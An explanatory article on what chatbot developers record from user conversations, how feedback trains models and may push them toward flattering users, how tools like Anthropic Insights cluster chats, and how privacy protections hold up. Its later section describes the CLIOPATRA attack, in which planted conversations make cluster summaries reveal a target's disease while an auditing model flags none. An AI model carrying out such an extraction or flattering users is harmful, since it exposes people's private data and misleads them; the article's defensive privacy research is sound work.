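# What AI developers learn from user conversations, and how that knowledge is used and misused

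## What interaction logs record and how models are trained on feedback

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude runs on machines its developer controls, so every message a user sends reaches the developer. An interaction log is the developer's stored record of prompts, replies, reactions and session data. Developers study these logs to learn how people use the models, search them for fraud and other misuse, and train later models on them. Training on these logs can also make a model flatter its users or become better at persuading them. How much this happens depends on what the logs contain and what the developer concludes from them.

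### One conversation and its record

Ruth, an invented user, has a free ChatGPT account. On Tuesday night she writes that she cannot stand her job and has about two months' savings, and she asks whether to hand in her notice this week. The reply is warm and encourages her to trust her instincts. She presses the thumbs-up button under it. On Wednesday evening she comes back and asks for help with a resignation letter.

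The categories of data in OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) are nearly the same. Applied to Ruth, they give roughly this record:

| What Ruth does | What the record gains |
|---|---|
| Opens an account | Name, contact details, date of birth |
| Asks about quitting | The text of her message and the reply, any file she attaches, date and time, IP address, rough location, browser and device |
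| Presses thumbs-up | The fact that she rated this reply, and how |
| Comes back on Wednesday | A new session with its own times and text |
| Keeps using ChatGPT with memory on | A running summary that might include "is thinking of leaving her job" |

ChatGPT's memory is stored separately from the chats. It began in 2024 as a list of facts, most of which users had told the chatbot to remember. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an announcement from June 2026, describes a newer system in which a background process reads many past chats and writes a description of the user, including preferences that she never phrased as an instruction. Ruth can read and correct a summary of it. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary may leave out some of what ChatGPT remembers, and deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it. OpenAI may train on both memories and chats from personal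 accounts unless the user turns off the training setting.

Pressing the thumbs-up changes what Anthropic keeps. Suppose Ruth had asked Claude instead, and had declined to let Anthropic train on her chats. Anthropic would normally keep them for 30 days, as it explained when it changed its consumer terms. If she pressed the thumbs-up, it would store the entire conversation, including everything she wrote before the rating, for up to five years. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company removes the link to the user's ID and does not combine the feedback with her other chats, but the rating allows it to study the conversation and train on it. Anthropic applies the same rule to business customers, whose chats it otherwise leaves out of training by default.

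### Ratings, behaviour and paid judges

Explicit feedback is a deliberate rating by the user, such as a thumbs-up, an emoji or a written comment. An implicit signal is behaviour that a developer reads as a judgement, whether or not the user meant it as one. Ruth's thumbs-up is explicit and her return on Wednesday is implicit. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tried both kinds of signal: "love" and thumbs reactions, written comments, and whether the user wrote again within ten minutes of a reply. Researchers use the two terms differently. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), also from Meta, calls a heart emoji implicit, although the user has to press and hold a reply to leave one. Its examples of usable feedback include the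 tone of the user's next message and whether the user comes back the next day.

Only 1–3% of users give explicit feedback, according to earlier work cited in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026), and they may well differ from other users. Behavioural data is attractive because it is available for every user, but somebody has to interpret it.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tried to interpret users' follow-up messages. They labelled each follow-up in 109 conversations from two public collections as praise, no feedback, or one of four kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake, pointing out a mistake and saying how to fix it, or asking for something that was missing. Complaints were frequent in later turns and praise was rare. When they had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from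 2024, sort the same messages into praise, complaint and neither, it got 55% right.

A current model would probably be a better classifier, but that would not settle what praise means. In one of the two collections, many of the prompts that drew praise came from people who were trying to get the model to break its rules and praised it to coax it further. Ruth's request for a resignation letter is neither praise nor complaint, but a system that counts "the user continued" as approval would record it as a success.

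Small behaviours such as mouse movements also give some information about which replies users prefer. Chang and colleagues paid 59 people to question chatbots about unfamiliar topics and, with their consent, recorded their mouse movements and (by webcam) where they looked. A reward model, meaning a model that scores replies, picked the reply the reader preferred about 55% of the time from the text alone, compared with 50% by chance. Adding the mouse and gaze data raised the figure to 64%, and users don't have to stop what they are doing to provide that data. However, the study was small, and 27 people did 80% of the tasks.

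Developers also pay annotators to compare two replies to the same prompt and mark which is better, often on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how the developer and the data vendor first agree on long written instructions that cover priorities and corner cases, after which the data arrives in weekly batches. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as one of the smaller ones.

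Annotators differ from Ruth mainly in having instructions. Their guidelines might tell them to mark down any advice that ignores the two months' savings, while Ruth has no guidelines and is rating how a reply felt at midnight. Han and colleagues count this in favour of users, since annotators may not share the priorities of the people who actually use the product. But somebody in distress at midnight may be a poor judge of financial advice. Annotators can be wrong too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that they work under time pressure, that reasonable annotators disagree, and that they may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

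### Observation, inference and experiment

A developer can read some facts directly from the log, such as that Ruth pressed the button at 11:52 p.m. Her age is less certain, because the date of birth she typed in may be false. OpenAI also estimates users' ages to give them an age-appropriate version of the product.

Guesses about a user's mood, illness or politics go further beyond the text. A late-night message from someone who cannot stand her job may be a sign of depression or just of a bad day. A question about a drug's side effects may concern the user's mother, and a request for a speech against rent control may be homework. Such guesses can be right more often than chance across a million users and still be wrong about a particular user. OpenAI states in its US policy that it does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about users. That commitment covers what the company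 does with the text, but the text remains in the log for as long as the company keeps it, and anyone who holds it could make the inference later.

Causes are even harder to establish. Ruth returned the day after a warm reply, perhaps because of the warmth, or perhaps because she needed a letter and would have returned after any reply. Reading her log more closely will not show which explanation is right. Comparing users who got warm replies with users who got cool ones will not show it either, because the two groups probably asked different things.

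An A/B test can settle it, for groups of users if not for Ruth. The developer assigns users at random to two versions of the chatbot and compares what they do. Since chance alone decides who gets which version, any difference too large to be luck comes from the version. Nie and colleagues typically gave each version 10% of the traffic and measured behaviour over one week. They report results as "lift", the percentage by which the average in the test group exceeds the average in the control group:

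lift = 100 × (test average / control average − 1)

If 40% of users return the next day under the old version and 42% under a warmer one, the lift is 5%. The developer has good evidence that warmth brings people back, but none about whether coming back did them any good. Ruth may find a better job within a month or run out of money within two, and neither outcome will be in the data unless she writes about it.

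### How feedback becomes training

A chatbot is built on a language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. A model with only this training is poor at answering questions. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model, which was asked to complete a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, online gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

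Developers correct this with further training. They usually begin with examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In its basic form:

1. The developer collects comparisons, each with one prompt, two replies and a person's choice between them.
2. It trains a reward model on the comparisons. This is usually a language model that the developer has altered so that it puts out a single number, a score, for each reply.
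3. The chatbot writes replies to a large number of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Developers commonly add a penalty that keeps the chatbot from drifting too far from its starting point.

The second step needs a rule that turns choices into scores. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry formula, in which r_A and r_B are the scores of replies A and B:

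P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose reply A is a question about how Ruth would pay her rent in the third month, and reply B is advice to trust her instincts. If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73%, because only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

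Training compares these predictions with what people chose. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if she picked B. In the second case, the adjustment moves the two scores closer together or reverses them. Over many thousands of comparisons, the scores come to reflect what people tended to choose.

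A comparison records only which of two replies the judge preferred. Lambert notes that the chosen reply need not be correct, and both may be wrong. Comparisons remain popular because it is easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, such choices also fit naturally into a formula of this kind.

Ruth's thumbs-up does not fit the formula, which compares two replies, because she saw only one. A developer can instead show some users two replies and ask which they prefer, as OpenAI has done in ChatGPT, or train a model to predict the reaction itself, as Meta has done with heart emojis. Lambert says that some companies use the choices they collect in their apps for training, while others use them only to compare models.

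RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. For mathematics and code, developers also train on automatic checks of whether the answer is right. Nobody can write such a check for whether Ruth should quit, so training on questions like hers presumably still depends heavily on human preferences, from annotators or users.

### Three uses of the same record

OpenAI can use Ruth's log to study how people use ChatGPT, to search for misuse or to train a later model. Authorised staff may also read it under conditions that OpenAI sets out in its help pages. The record is the same in each case, so whether its use helps her depends on what OpenAI is trying to achieve.

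A study of usage might show OpenAI that many people bring money decisions to the chatbot late at night, and the company might respond by having it ask about savings. OpenAI also uses past chats to choose which ads to show on free accounts with personalised ads switched on, though it does not share the chats with advertisers. Ruth, who is about to give up her salary, is a promising customer for a lender. Monitoring for misuse protects her if a thief takes over her account, but it could also get her into trouble if she had typed in anger that she wanted to hurt her manager.

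A thumbs-up accurately records that a reply pleased the user, so a developer that wants to know how its replies come across has good reason to collect it. But if the developer then trains the chatbot to earn more of them, the next person with two months' savings is more likely to be told to trust her instincts.

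## How developers study conversations in aggregate, and what they have found

Suppose Anthropic wanted to know how many people ask Claude about leaving their jobs. Ruth's conversation would add one to the count, and neither her name nor her savings would appear in the result. An aggregate insight like this one combines a short description of a group of conversations, such as "help with resigning from a job", with the number or share of conversations that fit it. A record about a person links a fact to a particular individual, as Ruth's log links her two months' savings to her account. Replacing Ruth's conversation with a stranger's on the same subject would change the record but not the aggregate.

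A summary of many conversations can still describe a single person if they all come from one account, and a summary of what a tiny firm's staff ask about is almost a record of each employee. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced Anthropic's tool for such studies, therefore treats as private anything that could identify a business of 15 people or a village of 100. Producing an aggregate also requires processing individual records, because a model has to read each conversation and write down what it is about before that conversation can be counted.

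### From conversations to clusters

Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights in 2026. Users send millions of messages a day, far more than staff could read, so the tool has Claude read a sample of conversations instead. The 2024 paper and Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describe the steps. For Ruth's request for a resignation letter, they would go roughly like this:

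1. A researcher chooses a sample and writes the facets, which are the questions that Claude will answer about every conversation. A facet can be open-ended ("What task is the user working on?"), multiple-choice or numeric. Ordinary software fills in simple facts such as the number of messages.
2. Claude reads each conversation and answers the facets, under instructions to leave out private details. For Ruth it might write "The user wants a letter of resignation."
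3. Software converts each open-ended answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers chosen so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists.
4. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into clusters. Ruth's answer probably lands near other requests for letters to employers.
5. The tool drops any cluster that has too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
6. Claude looks at examples from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a summary, again leaving out private details.
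7. A model reads the summaries and removes any cluster whose summary still contains private information.

The tool then arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, so that a researcher can start from "writing assistance" and work down to narrower topics. It tallies multiple-choice and numeric answers without clustering them. The researcher gets descriptions and counts and never sees a conversation. Anthropic gave outside testers at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the results of its 2026 studies, and they could not identify any.

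K-means needs the number of clusters, k, in advance. It begins with k provisional centres, assigns every answer to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its answers, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. In doing so it reduces the total squared distance between the answers and their centres:

total = Σ ‖xᵢ − cᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ is the embedding of answer i and cᵢ is the centre of its cluster. The algorithm returns k clusters whether or not the conversations fall into k natural groups. If Claude happens to write "letter of resignation" for some users and "note to an employer" for others, one topic may be split into two clusters, each half the size. Anthropic warns that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters, and recommends multiple-choice facets for measuring how common something is.

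Tamkin and colleagues tested the tool on 19,476 artificial chats, which a model had written to fit known topics. The tool identified the right broad topic for 94% of them, compared with 5% for random guessing. When Anthropic's researchers checked clusters by hand, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their cluster's description. These results are good evidence that the tool can sort conversations by topic, although an artificial chat written to fit one topic is easier to sort than many real ones. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations span several topics, but the tool puts each conversation in only one cluster.

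Both figures come from facets about topics. Anthropic did not test facets in which Claude judges a model's behaviour or a user's emotional state, and it tells researchers not to cite the 2024 accuracy figures to support them. Several of the most interesting findings from 2026 depend on these untested facets.

### What people bring to Claude

Web and mobile app development was the largest category in the 2024 paper's sample of a million conversations from free and Pro accounts, at just over 10%. Tamkin and colleagues also found thousands of small, unexpected clusters, including dream interpretation and asking Claude to run a tabletop role-playing game. By November 2025, Anthropic could distinguish more than 3,000 work tasks in its sample. The ten most common, mostly related to coding, made up 24% of conversations.

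Results about politics depend heavily on when the conversations took place. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives figures from 250,000 conversations in one week, some time before mid-October. About 5.75% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. In about 0.01% of them, people asked Claude whom or what to vote for.

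That last figure amounts to 25 conversations at most. Claude must have wrongly flagged very few, because an error in even one ordinary conversation in a thousand would have made the total about ten times higher. Missed cases are harder to rule out. Someone filling out a ballot who asks which of two judges is tougher on crime may want a decision without asking for one. But even if Claude missed nine such requests out of ten, the true share would be about 0.1%, so it seems safe to call them rare that week. The share of people who asked was probably higher than the share of conversations, since someone who asked once may have had dozens of other chats.

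*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an outside analysis of data Anthropic released, similarly found that users get information from Claude rather than recommendations, and that they seek more information near elections.

The 2026 midterms fitted that pattern. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), about 10% of US conversations on Election Day touched on politics and more than 5% concerned elections or voting, around ten times the October share. The October figures alone would therefore have understated how much voters use Claude on Election Day. Most people still wanted information, but those asking about judicial races and ballot measures were much more likely to want help weighing the options or deciding. Anthropic had reported a share below 1% for election topics in the weeks before the 2024 presidential election.

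Anthropic had its own questions about its product, but in the spring of 2026 it also let three outside groups study theirs, in a pilot it described that August in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*. The groups were the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each group designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic ran the studies, and the groups were free to publish results it might dislike.

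The Stanford group wanted to know how much is at stake when people use Claude. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, had Claude consider how hard each task would be to undo, who would see the result, and how much harm a mistake would do. Claude then put the conversation into one of four tiers, or into a fifth category for conversations without a task. The last column of this table recalculates the shares over the whole sample of 249,834 conversations:

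| Category | An example from the instructions to Claude | Share of conversations with a task | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ephemeral | Personal notes | 20% | 13% |
| Operational | A draft presentation for a team | 24% | 16% |
| Consequential | A client email that needs careful wording | 44% | 29% |
| High-stakes | A contract with legal liability | 12% | 8% |
| No task with clear stakes | Casual chat | – | 34% |

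Anthropic announced that people delegated consequential tasks in over half of Claude conversations. The figure is 56% of the conversations that had a task, or about 37% of all conversations. Shao and colleagues also report that Claude teaches in 67% of conversations, but this excludes the 30% in which the user was not trying to learn anything, and the share of the whole sample is about 47%. Both findings are still substantial, and the first conflicts with earlier research, which found that people mostly gave AI work they would not be held accountable for.

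The results also depend on what counts as consequential. The tier includes onboarding documents for new staff, so a fairly ordinary conversation can qualify. Ruth's resignation letter probably would, since it goes to her employer and is hard to take back. Her question on Tuesday about whether to resign at all might not, because Claude is instructed to set aside "pure Q&A with no deliverable" and she had asked only for advice. A measure of the stakes of people's *tasks* can therefore leave out some of the conversations with the highest stakes for the people having them.

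### Who is in charge, and how well it goes

Shao and colleagues found that the person led and Claude assisted in 72% of conversations, while Claude did the work with little or no human input in 18%. That share was highest for presentations, at 59%, and only 5% for requests for personal medical guidance.

A different definition gives a lower figure. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* reports that 52% of conversations in Anthropic's November 2025 sample counted as "augmentation", meaning that the user worked together with Claude. The sample and the question both differed, so the gap does not mean that people took more control of Claude between November and the spring.

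The low figure for medical guidance may also be misleading. A person who asks Claude about a symptom has to decide what to do next, so the conversation will look human-led even if the person then does exactly what Claude suggested. Shao and colleagues raise a related problem with their finding that people used Claude's output unchanged in only 13% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 21% of ephemeral ones. The true shares are probably lower still, because some users edit the text after the chat ends and the log doesn't include those edits.

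About half of all conversations contained some friction, which Shao and colleagues define as anything that slows the user's progress, from a vague request to an invented fact. The most common cause, in 42% of these conversations, was mistakes on both sides, where the user left something out and Claude guessed wrong. When users challenged Claude's reasoning, the friction was productive 81.5% of the time. Shao and colleagues advise users to engage actively in this way. The advice is sensible, but the figure only weakly supports it. People who can spot a flaw in Claude's reasoning probably know the subject already and would have done well anyway. Also, a model judged from the transcript whether the friction was productive, and no one asked the users.

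The Oxford group is studying how people feel while they use Claude. In its early results, users tended to feel positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. They were more intellectually engaged when Claude was eccentric. Absorption, frustration and enjoyment were also related to one another much as they were in a separate study of everyday web browsing.

When warm replies and happy users appear together, the warmth may be making users happier, or cheerful users may be drawing warmer replies. The measurement may also be biased, because Claude reads the transcript and rates both its own warmth and the user's mood. If a friendly exchange inclines it to rate both highly, the two will be correlated in the results even where the user felt nothing in particular. A user who thanks Claude for a warm reply could be relieved or just polite.

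METR is trying to measure how much time people save with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a version of Claude that writes and runs software over many steps. Its users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), an earlier and smaller exercise, used this ratio:

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / estimated time with AI

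In the new study, METR uses Claude to estimate how long each task would have taken without AI, then compares the estimate with the time the task actually took. Early results suggest newer models save significantly more time than older ones. METR also compared Claude's estimates with known completion times from a previous study of developers and found that they were correlated.

A correlation shows that Claude can tell long tasks from short ones, but it doesn't establish how much time Claude saves. Suppose a task would take a developer two hours alone and takes one hour with Claude, so the true speedup factor is 2. If Claude's estimates are always double the true time, it will estimate four hours and the factor will come out as 4, even though the correlation is perfect. Comparing two models is safer, because an error that doubles both factors leaves their ratio unchanged. METR's sample suits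 this comparison because it covers the days before and after a new Claude model came out. The comparison could still be misleading if people gave the new model different work, such as large tasks they would never have attempted by hand.

METR also noted in the earlier exercise that, in logs from coding agents, the message one agent sends to start another can look just like one that a person typed. A check of 100 messages labeled as human from its most advanced user found none that were obviously mislabeled.

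### Checking categories without reading the chats

Nobody compared Claude's answers in these studies with the conversations behind them. The outside researchers had no access to the conversations, and Anthropic's employees do not read them when they use the tool for research. Anthropic has published the exact outputs the three groups received, so anyone can redo the analysis from the clusters onwards, but they have to trust the step from conversations to clusters or test it elsewhere.

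The groups tested it on WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. For each facet, Shao and colleagues picked ten conversations, labelled them by hand and compared their labels with those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. At first the labels matched 56% of the time. They then clarified the facet definitions wherever the labels differed, until agreement on those conversations reached 100%.

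Ten conversations are too few to establish how accurate a facet is. A facet that is right only 74% of the time would still get all ten right about once in twenty tries (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). That calculation also assumes the facet was tested on new conversations, but Shao and colleagues kept adjusting its wording until it worked on these ten. Accuracy on these ten did improve from 56%, but the facet's accuracy on other conversations is unknown.

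They also ran the facets on 10,000 WildChat conversations to see whether the answers spread across the categories or piled up in one. The measure was normalised entropy:

H_norm = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log K

Here K is the number of categories and pⱼ is the share of conversations in category j. The result is 0 if every conversation falls into the same category and 1 if all categories are equally full. The facet for the stakes of tasks scored 0.75. This shows that the facet separates conversations into groups, but not that it groups them correctly, since a model that picked categories at random with equal probability would score close to 1.

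WildChat also differs from the conversations the groups wanted to study. It leans towards casual and creative use, and Tamkin and colleagues found that it contains many requests to write prompts for image generators. Anthropic reports that some questions which worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Its researchers normally rewrite their questions over several weeks, but the outside groups could not, because every new set of results would have needed another privacy review. Anthropic removed one of the Oxford group's facets because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased question had made the cluster descriptions misleading. Such an error would be much harder to notice if the descriptions were plausible.

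The worst wording doesn't let Claude answer "nothing". Anthropic's example is a facet that asks for each user's attitude to running. Claude will find one in every conversation, and might decide that a person who wants book recommendations dislikes running because people read sitting down. The same thing happens when a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation. Even if Claude helped Ruth with her letter well, it will still come up with a complaint, perhaps that it did not ask about her notice period. Across 250,000 conversations, such complaints would form large clusters with alarming titles, although most conversations were fine.

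As a remedy, Anthropic recommends either including an explicit "nothing notable" option or using a separate filter to pick out the relevant conversations first. Shao and colleagues did both. Their facet for stakes has the category for conversations without a task, and Claude described friction only in conversations where it had first found some. A second filter gives a rough check on the table above. In a separate yes-or-no question, Claude judged that 7.8% of conversations involved a high-stakes task, close to the 8% in the table. Because the same model answered both times from nearly the same definition, the match shows that its answers are consistent, but they could still be wrong.

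Even with good facets, the titles of clusters tend to sound worse than the conversations in them. The instructions for writing titles slightly favor ones "that clearly describe harmful behavior", which makes sense because Anthropic's safety staff also use the tool to look for abuse. Claude also tends to name a problem when asked to assess a conversation. According to Anthropic, it can label ordinary agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy" and a correct answer given without hedging "overconfidence". A cluster with a title about sycophancy is a reason to look into the problem, but its size can't be used to estimate how often Claude flatters people.

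Users could help with much of this. Ruth, for example, knows whether the letter mattered and whether the warm reply made her feel better. If a few hundred people agreed to label their own conversations using the same facets, researchers could compare those labels with Claude's and work out how often it misjudges the stakes of a task or the user's mood.

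## Whether aggregate summaries keep individuals private

Suppose Anthropic published a cluster called "help with resigning from a job", and Ruth's conversation was one of the 60 in it. Her manager could read that description and learn nothing about her. But if the description mentioned a pharmacist in a small coastal town with two months' savings, the manager might recognise her even without her name.

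A developer can try to keep summaries from exposing individuals by removing identifying details, by publishing only what is true of a large enough group, or by adding random noise so that no one person's data can change the result much. Anthropic Insights, the tool that sorts Claude conversations into clusters, removes details and sets minimum group sizes but adds no noise. According to Tamkin and colleagues, formal privacy guarantees are hard to apply to a tool that produces detailed written descriptions. Some outside privacy researchers think the tool is unsafe without such a guarantee.

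### Removing details and setting minimum sizes

Tamkin and colleagues measured how much private information survives each step. They had a model rate text from 1 (identifies a person or a very small group) to 5 (identifies nobody), with 3 meaning that the details fit a few thousand people. In a sample of 5,000 raw conversations, about 10% scored 1 or 2. After Claude reduced each conversation to a short answer, about 1.5% of the answers scored 1 or 2, and no cluster description scored below 4. The rating model was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples. However, the unsafe examples were made by adding invented private details, such as names and addresses, to safe descriptions, and such details are relatively easy to spot.

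A combination of ordinary facts can also identify someone, as with the pharmacist. Minimum group sizes help because if 60 people fit a description, a reader can't tell which of them is Ruth. But if all 60 share a secret, anyone who knows that Ruth is in the group learns her secret. The minimum also fails if a snoop controls the other 59 accounts.

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested removal and minimum sizes together on a deliberately leaky system. Mehta generated 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics and gave each a 60% chance of containing a "canary", a made-up string such as a fake email address. A canary in a published summary means the system has leaked. Software clustered the conversations and described each cluster by quoting examples from it. Of the 52 clusters that contained canaries, 50 (96%) leaked at least one, although only 51 of the 1,835 canaries leaked.

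Mehta then published only clusters of at least 25 conversations and deleted any text that looked like an email address, phone number, postcode or canary. The leaks stopped, and the number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32. The missing clusters had held only about 7% of the canaries, so the topics lost were small.

The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because the filter searched for the kinds of string that Mehta had planted. As Mehta acknowledges, the filter would miss a person described in ordinary words, and the minimum counted conversations rather than people. The 96% figure is also not an estimate for Anthropic Insights, in which Claude paraphrases instead of quoting. The experiment mostly shows that developers should not quote users in published summaries.

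Readers can sometimes work out the size of a withheld category by subtraction. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations, reported as 70% "low" frustration and 29% "medium". The tool withholds the "high" category because it is too small, but readers can infer that it contains the one remaining conversation. Anthropic does not count this as a privacy harm in itself, which seems right for 100 strangers, since nobody knows whose conversation it was. But if the description pointed to the staff of one school, the head teacher would know that somebody there had been very frustrated, and might have a good idea who. Merging "medium" and "high" into one category would hide that conversation's rating.

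### A limit on what one person's data can change

Differential privacy limits how much the published result can depend on any one person, whatever the reader already knows. The definition compares two data sets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them includes a particular person's data and the other does not. A procedure M, which includes some randomness, turns a data set into a publication. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible publications,

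P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. δ (delta) is an allowance for rare failures, which developers set close to zero.

Suppose a developer wants to publish how many people asked about resigning. The count is 400 without Ruth and 401 with her, so anyone who knew about the other 400 could tell from the exact figure that she had asked. With ε = 1, the developer could add a random number that usually falls between −3 and 3. It might publish 399 or 402, and either figure could easily have come from the data with or without Ruth. Noise of this size barely affects a count of 400 but would make a count of 2 useless.

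The value of ε limits what Ruth's manager can learn. Say the manager thinks there is a 1% chance that Ruth is in the data, which is odds of 1 to 99. With δ = 0, a publication can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. For ε = 1, that is a factor of about 2.72, which would raise the manager's estimate to at most about 2.7%. This limit holds even if the manager controls every other account in the data, a guarantee that no minimum group size provides.

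The limit applies only to what Ruth's own data adds. If a study finds that most pharmacists in her town want to leave their jobs, the manager will suspect more strongly that she wants to leave, whether or not the study included her data.

### What the guarantee costs

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, built this kind of guarantee into a tool modelled on Anthropic's. The Google researchers' system works like this:

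1. A model summarises each conversation, and software converts the summary into an embedding, as in Anthropic's tool.
2. A differentially private version of k-means produces cluster centres with noise in them. Each conversation joins the nearest centre.
3. The system adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops those that fall below a threshold.
4. A model picks up to five keywords for each of a sample of conversations, from a fixed list of about 200. The system adds noise to the keyword tallies and keeps the most common ones.
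5. A model writes the cluster's description from those keywords alone.

The last step makes the guarantee possible. The model that writes the description never receives a conversation, so it has no private details to reveal, even if it follows instructions badly. Anthropic's tool instead relies on Claude to leave out private details from the conversations it reads.

Each noisy step uses up part of the total ε, and the parts add up. Liu and colleagues tested four settings on a public collection of chats. They measured topic coverage, the share of topics found by an unprotected pipeline that the private summaries also captured. In this table, the totals include 1 for cluster sizes and 1 for choosing the keyword list, and the last column applies the manager's calculation to one conversation, ignoring δ:

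| Total ε | Topic coverage | Highest level a 1% suspicion could reach |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 91% | No limit |
| 17 | 72% | Almost 100% |
| 14 | 46% | Almost 100% |
| 8 | 27% | 97% |
| 5 | 8% | 60% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the loosest private setting to 300 at the strictest. Liu and colleagues attributed much of the loss to the private clustering step, which placed some cluster centres so badly that no conversations were assigned to them. Even the strictest setting, which lost nearly all the topics, gave much weaker protection than ε = 1.

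The last column gives worst cases, and real attackers may be much less successful. A developer with more data could probably get better coverage at the same ε, because the noise in a count stays the same size while the count grows.

A model comparing the private and unprotected summaries chose the private ones 62–70% of the time, but when a model scored the summaries separately, both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5. One user had asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. The unprotected system filed this under "Russian Language Support and Communication", and the private one under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would penalize this loss of detail more than the model did.

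Urania's guarantee also covers each conversation separately rather than each person. If Ruth has ten conversations in the data, the guarantee for all of them together is weaker, with an ε roughly ten times as large. At ε = 1 per conversation, her total would be 10, which would allow a 1% suspicion to rise above 99%.

*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) presents a method that protects each user as a whole by capping how much they can contribute. Before looking at the private data, the researcher fixes a list of concepts, such as "sensitive skin" for reviews of beauty products. The system gives each review a total weight of at most 1, spread over up to three concepts. It adds up each user's weights, scales them down if the total exceeds the cap, then combines users and adds noise. In tests on Amazon and Yelp reviews with a cap of 1 per user,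 the simpler versions of the method kept nearly all the weight of the most common concepts. Razeghi did not test the method on chatbot logs.

A fixed list works for a researcher who wants to know whether job worries are growing, but it cannot reveal uses that nobody thought to list. Finding those uses is one of the main reasons Anthropic built its tool.

### Planted conversations

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) studied an attacker who plants conversations in the data as well as reading the published clusters. This attacker knows the target's age, gender and one symptom, perhaps from a friend or social media, and wants to find out what disease the target has. The attacker can open a few accounts and knows how the tool is set up. The attacker writes the planted conversations to get them grouped in the same cluster as the target's chat and to make the cluster's description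 reveal the disease.

They attacked a copy of the tool on their own computers, not Anthropic's live system. For each of 100 artificial medical chats, they mixed the chat and the planted conversations with 1,000 chats from WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They ran the tool with four families of models and let the attacker stay silent when the clusters revealed nothing:

| Models running the tool | Target chats for which the attacker named a disease | Correct answers among those |
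|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 65% | 98.4% |
| Llama (Meta) | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma (Google) | 19% | 100% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 17% | 100% |

The 65% therefore comes from a version of the tool that Anthropic does not run. With Claude models, for which Anthropic wrote the tool's instructions, the attacker got 17 of the 100. That is still a serious failure, because the attacker knew which answers to trust. A strong model that guessed from the age, gender and symptom alone was right about 22% of the time, but it could not tell which of its guesses were right.

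Larger samples protected most targets. When the attacker knew five symptoms and the tool ran on Claude models, the attacker learned the disease in 26% of targeted chats with a sample of 1,000 conversations, 8% with 10,000, and 2% with 100,000. The attacker's answers were all still correct, though there were only about two at the largest size. Anthropic's 2026 studies used about 250,000 conversations each, more than Annamalai and colleagues tested.

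The tool's final check, an auditing model, flagged none of the 163 cluster descriptions from which the attacker had extracted a disease. It rated more than half of them 5 out of 5. Its stated reasons were that the descriptions contained no names or places, and that ages and genders are common.

The auditor was checking for the wrong danger. These explanations are reasonable if the question is whether a stranger could identify the patient, but this attacker already knows who the patient is and wants to learn one more fact. A stronger model in the same role did no better. Removing more details would help only up to a point, since a useful summary of chats about meningitis has to mention meningitis.

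Adding noise did help. Against the researchers' own version of Urania with ε = 25, the attacker answered only 15–51% of questions correctly, depending on the models, even though a guarantee that loose rules out almost nothing in theory. With ε = 50, the attacker answered 58–100% correctly.

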